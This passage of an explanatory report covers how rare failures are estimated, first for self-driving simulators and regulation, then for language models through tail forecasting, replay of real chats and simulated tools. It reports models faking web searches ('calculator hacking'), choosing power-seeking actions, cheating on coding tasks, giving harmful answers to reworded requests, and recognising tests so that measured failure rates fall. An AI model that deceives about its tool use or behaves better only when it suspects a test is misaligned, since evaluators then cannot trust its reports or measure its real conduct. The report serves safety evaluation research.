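The model can convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with both camera and lidar data, and this feature would be easier to check. Waymo considers it the most realistic of its methods because it starts from real images. An evaluator could mount a dashcam on a test car that has lidar, convert the footage, and compare the generated lidar data with the real scan. The test could take place somewhere the fleet doesn't yet operate.

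### Events nobody has modelled

Even a simulator that can generate anything someone describes leaves out events that nobody thinks to describe. An evaluator can use the Good-Turing method to estimate how often such events will occur. The chance that the next event will be of a kind not seen before is roughly the share of past events whose kind has appeared only once.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 200 of them were each the only one of its kind. About 2 percent of the next unusual events should then be of a kind the fleet has not recorded before. If the fleet records 100 unusual events a week, its engineers can expect about two new kinds every week.

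The estimate is valid only if the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions, so it doesn't apply to a new city. It also depends on how finely engineers divide the categories. If they file a sofa and a mattress together as "furniture", they will find fewer new kinds than if they separate them. The estimate also measures how often new events occur but not how dangerous they are.

A new event doesn't necessarily cause a failure. A car that slows down for any large object it can't identify may handle a sofa correctly without ever having seen one. Evaluators can test this fallback behaviour by simulating many strange objects, which don't all have to be realistic. But the fallback can fail if the car doesn't notice that anything is unusual, and stopping can itself be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing.

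Regulators also have to decide what a system must respond to. At a UN working party in May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the meetings. The draft rules already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

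### What regulators ask of a simulator

The global rules that the UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 come in two versions, so that countries with different approval systems can use the same technical requirements. One is UN Regulation No. 185 and the other is a Global Technical Regulation. The states that voted for the second included China, Japan and the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on three other kinds of evidence:

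- how the manufacturer manages safety;
- its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough;
- monitoring of the vehicles in service.

A manufacturer can use simulation as evidence but must show that the results are credible. The same applies to its track and road tests, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer must also document the suitable uses and limitations of each simulation toolchain, meaning the simulator, its models and supporting software. GlobalAutoRegs lists this requirement as a late addition from June.

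rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, from a company that sells simulators, gives a longer list based on the draft. Manufacturers must also describe their assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. rFpro adds that the rules state what a manufacturer must demonstrate but are deliberately a framework.

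That flexibility is reasonable, because a simulator accurate enough for parking may be useless for motorway driving. But it leaves many decisions to the manufacturer and the assessor, including which results to compare and how large a difference to accept. A list of limitations, like a list of operating conditions, also contains only what someone has noticed.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, gives January 2027 as the date it takes effect. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the regulation won't bind countries that object to it or give notice that they don't intend to apply it. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) listed it for discussion in September.

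The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has published guidance on them, including a technical appendix on how to assess the credibility of virtual tests. The rules originally limited manufacturers to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed the limit for automated valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h but did not change the rules on simulation.

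The rules for the new parking tests can leave out objects that a system can't detect. The car must stop for the "smallest relevant object" in several places, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The regulation defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies it. A system that can't detect a crawling toddler could therefore pass these tests with a larger object. The approval authority can demand additional scenarios, but these would cover a crawling toddler only if someone there thought to include one.

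## Sampling the uses of language models and agents

A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list its inputs the way a regulator can list the ramps, curves and obstacles that a parking system will meet. The same is true of an agent, which is a language model that also uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An evaluator still wants to know how often the system fails in use, but open text makes this much harder to determine in four ways.

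Text has no agreed parameters. When a car cuts in, a slightly shorter gap makes the situation slightly more dangerous, but a small change of wording can have a very large effect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models under test. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original request and 19 percent for the most effective rewording.

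The operational distribution also changes over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service. A typical misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it, though changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this.

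Users can also adapt when a model refuses a request, rewording it until a version works, whereas other drivers seldom look for a self-driving car's weaknesses. Deployed models also answer billions of queries a day, while test sets usually contain only hundreds or thousands.

### One failure in a million queries

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one of every million queries. An evaluator who tests 10,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of seeing no failures, but 100 million queries in deployment should produce about 100. By the 3/p rule, finding no failures in the test shows only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 30,000 failures in that deployment.

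An average failure rate of one in a million can arise in different ways. One query in a million may always cause the failure, or every query may cause it with a probability of one in a million, since a model usually chooses its words partly at random. If the evaluator collects 100 responses to each of the 10,000 queries, the extra responses add no information in the first case but are as informative as new queries in the second.

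*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) generalises this point. An evaluator who collects one response per query learns only the average failure probability. If that is 1 percent and users repeat each query 100 times, the share of queries that fail at least once could be anywhere from 1 percent, if those queries always fail and the rest never do, to 63 percent, if every query has the same 1 percent chance of failing each time. Collecting n responses per query narrows the range, but doesn't determine the share that would fail at least once in more than n attempts, however many queries the evaluator tests.

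Real models fall between the two cases. Angell and colleagues gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when they always picked the most likely next word. It answered 74 percent harmfully at least once when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to predict failures that have not appeared in testing. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly produce no failure in an ordinary test, but it is closer to failure than a query with a probability of one in a billion, so it serves as a kind of near-accident.

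The method has six steps:

1. The evaluator draws m test queries from the distribution expected in deployment and estimates the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Each p becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. The evaluator keeps the ten highest scores and estimates what share S of all queries would score higher than each. For the i-th highest score, a standard estimate is i/(m + 1).
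4. Least-squares regression fits a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b.
5. In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest should score about as high as the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
6. The evaluator converts this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which is also used to extrapolate from near-accidents to collisions. The line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. All 1,000 test queries would probably have passed, but a deployment of 100,000 queries should contain one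 that elicits the failure one time in ten.

From the same line, an evaluator can calculate the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With the elicitation probabilities of the ordinary test queries added, the evaluator can also estimate the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets a single response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This chance can be high when no single query is dangerous. A million queries at one in a million each give 63 percent.

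Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated the requests with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without safety limits. In a second experiment, they varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast how often it would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The baseline in the table fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. A factor of 50 means the forecast was typically 50 times too high or too low.

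| Forecast | Typical error, top-ten line | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a threshold, from 1,000 tests | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 tests | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |
| Share of standing instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | factor of 11 | factor of 13,000 |

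The first row averages over test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts of the riskiest request were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high.

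Most of these results concern the probability that a model produces one fixed harmful sentence, or a keyword within it, because a program can calculate that probability without collecting responses. A harmful answer can take many other forms. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues collected 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a substance-specific keyword appeared anywhere in them. Their forecasts of whether at least one query would have an elicitation probability above one half were correct 75 percent of the time.

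Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten scores depend a lot on which queries are in the test set. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which excludes users who adapt. They checked forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 10,000 tests to 100 million queries spans four orders of magnitude, but they expect the method to extend further.

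### Rare kinds of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts, marked as toxic, from WildChat, a public chat collection. They used a test set to forecast the highest probability, across a larger set of prompts, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low, even though the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts.

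They split the error into parts. Random noise in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the low share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. If the true tail isn't a straight line, the error can go either way. But if deployment contains a rare kind of query that is missing from the test set, the forecast tends to be too low. For example, if one query in 100,000 is in a mixture of languages that the model handles badly, a test set of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance of containing one, while a million queries in deployment will contain about ten. A line fitted to a test set without such a query describes only the other queries. The evaluator sees no sign of the error, as with an importance sampler that misses a failure type.

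To make the forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that the riskiest scores in a large set of inputs fall on the line fitted to a small set, and they block any update that would make an input riskier. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a median factor of 3.3. The training presumably helps only with rare kinds of input that the large set includes.

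More test queries would also help, and the number needed can be surprisingly large. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how quickly highly toxic responses become rarer as toxicity increases. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the shape of this tail by 0.28, almost three times the smallest change Zhou had decided to count. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The curve fitted to the smaller sample had nevertheless passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

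### From single words to whole answers

The earlier *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often a random input would make a given token (a word or part of a word) the top choice of each of three tiny models, with one, two and four layers. It did not forecast behavior in a larger deployment. It used about 4.3 billion runs per case to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It then tested how well each method could estimate them from 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these events even once.

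Two of the methods use importance sampling, choosing inputs that make the target token more likely. Another, called quadratic logit decomposition, works from ordinary runs without searching for failures. It records the model's internal activity just before the output, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines the first part of every record with the second part of every other. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial records, and the method estimates the target token's probability as the share of them that would produce it. The combinations are valid only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

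Importance sampling was more accurate, but it works only if someone can find a failing input, so Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue the other approach. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code, of its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Both their behaviours and their inputs were unrealistic. A developer could simply block a single dangerous token, and the inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently of each other. Later work has relaxed some of these limits:

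- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the rare event into more common steps, as multilevel splitting does. It reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and so returns zero, and that the independence assumption mainly causes overestimates.
- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the cross-entropy method on arithmetic word problems generated from templates. A small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the errors, which makes a biased sampler efficient.
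- Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a given query. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, collect its responses, and weight them by how likely the original model was to give them. About 500 responses are enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.
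- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's responses. They turn random numbers into prompts, then use splitting to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations.

The last method defines exactly how likely each prompt is, but people don't write prompts by random sampling. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

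Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the riskiest of a set of unseen queries. However, their task was much easier than forecasting what millions of strangers will ask. They had split 7,725 rewordings at random, so almost every original request had versions in both the test set and the unseen set, and the unseen set was only slightly more than twice as large as the test set.

### Replaying real conversations

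All these estimates depend on a distribution of queries, and the most direct way to get one is to sample real traffic. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, take conversations that users had with an earlier model and remove identifying information. They cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next response. Another model grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of forbidden content, such as hate, and the other nine are mostly kinds of deception, such as lying about the use of tools. Williams and colleagues use the share of bad responses to forecast how often the new model will misbehave once deployed.

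The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four models in the GPT-5 series. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The study also compared replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, replay was right in 20 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

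For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that the rate of each kind of misbehaviour would stay the same as with the previous model. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed substantially.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, most of their largest errors remained. These errors therefore came mainly from differences between the test software and the real service, as with an inaccurate driving simulator. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

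The sample excludes business accounts, programs that call the model directly, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who don't share their data. Replay also stops at the new model's response, so it doesn't show how users would react. The researchers saw little improvement when they simulated further turns, but those are the turns in which a user would rewrite a request that the new model had refused.

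Rare failures are still hard to find by sampling. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming that the audit would notice anything that appeared ten times, they could rule out only new behaviours more common than about one in 35,000. A one-in-a-million failure would appear less than once on average in a sample of that size. They note that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million, and they suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling. OpenAI says an advantage of replay is that coverage depends on computing power instead of the manual work of writing tests. For a failure rate of one in a million, the 3/p rule requires 3 million conversations without a failure, which a large developer could probably run.

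Outside evaluators don't have private chat logs, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need realistic tests. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, these forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly identified the model with the higher rate of misbehaviour 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

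### Invented users and simulated tools

Evaluators can also have a language model invent the situations. Jones and colleagues had one write 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants, varying the field of work (such as sales or medicine) and the assistant's personality. These categories resemble the conditions in an ODD, but covering them all doesn't give a failure rate either. Eshra and colleagues mention Bloom, a tool that generates scenarios for a specified behaviour and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs in them. This doesn't measure how often it occurs in deployment.

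Unlike a chat, a single agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. An evaluator can rarely recreate all of these as they were, and running an untested agent on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools. When the agent tries to read a file, for example, the second model generates plausible contents.

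They tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first the replies were easy to recognise as fake. A third model, shown the real ending of a session and a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical request gets the original answer;
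- a copy of the code as it stood at that moment, in which the simulator can run commands;
- a searchable store of past tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

With all four, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce. The judge was a language model, so an agent might still find a difference. The first kind of help is less useful when the new agent takes a different route from the old one, which is likely if it fails in a new way.

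### Tests that a model recognises

Unlike a car's braking, a language model's behaviour may change during a test if the text contains signs of one. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A test with such signs is unrealistic, even if every sentence in it is something a user might write.

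Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether a conversation was real or a test. They also checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned an alignment test, and whether that reasoning discussed the oversight process more generally.

| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning discusses oversight |
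|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Replacing written tests with real conversations therefore removed nearly all the signs of a test. Many of those signs were crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The 5 percent of real conversations that the model classified as tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

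The effect on a failure estimate is easy to calculate. If the model recognises a share a of the tests, fails at rate r when it doesn't recognise a test and at rate r′ when it does, the evaluator measures

(1 − a) × r + a × r′.

Suppose r is one in 1,000 and the model never fails in a test it recognises. If it recognises only the tests for scheming that it mentions in its reasoning, the measured rate is 0.73 in 1,000, which is close to r. If it recognises every test that a fresh copy can identify when asked, the measured rate is one in 10 million. Nobody knows where the measured rate would fall between these two figures, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and may be able to identify a test when asked but never consider the question otherwise.

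More tests don't correct this bias. If a model recognises 99 percent of 30,000 tests as tests and passes them all, only about 300 measure its behaviour when unobserved. By the 3/p rule, those 300 show that it fails less than once in 100 unobserved cases, whereas 30,000 unrecognised tests would have shown less than once in 10,000. The bias could also make a model look worse than it is, because it might cheat more freely on a coding exercise if it concludes that nobody will use the code.

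An evaluator only needs the model to suspect a test as often as it does in real use, and replaying real conversations comes close to achieving this. But ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to do serious damage. A written test can create such a chance in every run, but the more extraordinary the chance, the more the scenario looks like a test. Wu and Hilton describe a possible solution, which is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a small probability. The model then couldn't pass by behaving well only on inputs that look like tests. Their methods can't yet estimate this probability for whole actions, and the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident.

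### A narrow declared domain

Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by giving language models an ODD. For example, the operator of an assistant that answers questions about train tickets and can issue refunds can collect a month of conversations and draw a representative sample. The refund tool also has parameters, such as the amount and the type of ticket. If 30,000 conversations produce no wrong refund, the rate is below one in 10,000, and an assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a year would make fewer than ten such errors. Nobody can make a comparable statement about everything a general assistant does. The forecasts of Williams and colleagues already apply only to a defined part of ChatGPT's traffic, so declaring an ODD would mainly make the limits of such evidence explicit.

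One objection is that a domain of text is hard to enforce. DRIVE PILOT can check its speed against its limit, but a ticket assistant has to judge whether a message is about tickets, and the component that judges is usually another learned system with rare failures of its own. A user may also deliberately disguise a forbidden request as a question about a refund, whereas a flood outside a car's ODD involves no deception. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues collected show how much phrasing can affect a model's behavior even when nobody intends to deceive it.

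A second objection is that people want general assistants because they can't say in advance what they will ask. A domain broad enough to cover such assistants would bring back the original sampling problem, and a narrow one would let the developer classify most harmful uses as outside it. A developer also can't test the general model once and leave operators to narrow its use, because the standing instructions that create a ticket assistant may also change how the model behaves.

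Defenders of the idea can partly answer this by limiting what the system can do instead of what it can discuss. Ordinary software can refuse any refund above 200 euros, whatever the model writes, and can let an agent read a database but not change it. The evaluator then doesn't need to predict every conversation to know the largest possible refund. Such limits cap the damage from each failure but don't make failures rarer, and they don't help when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon.
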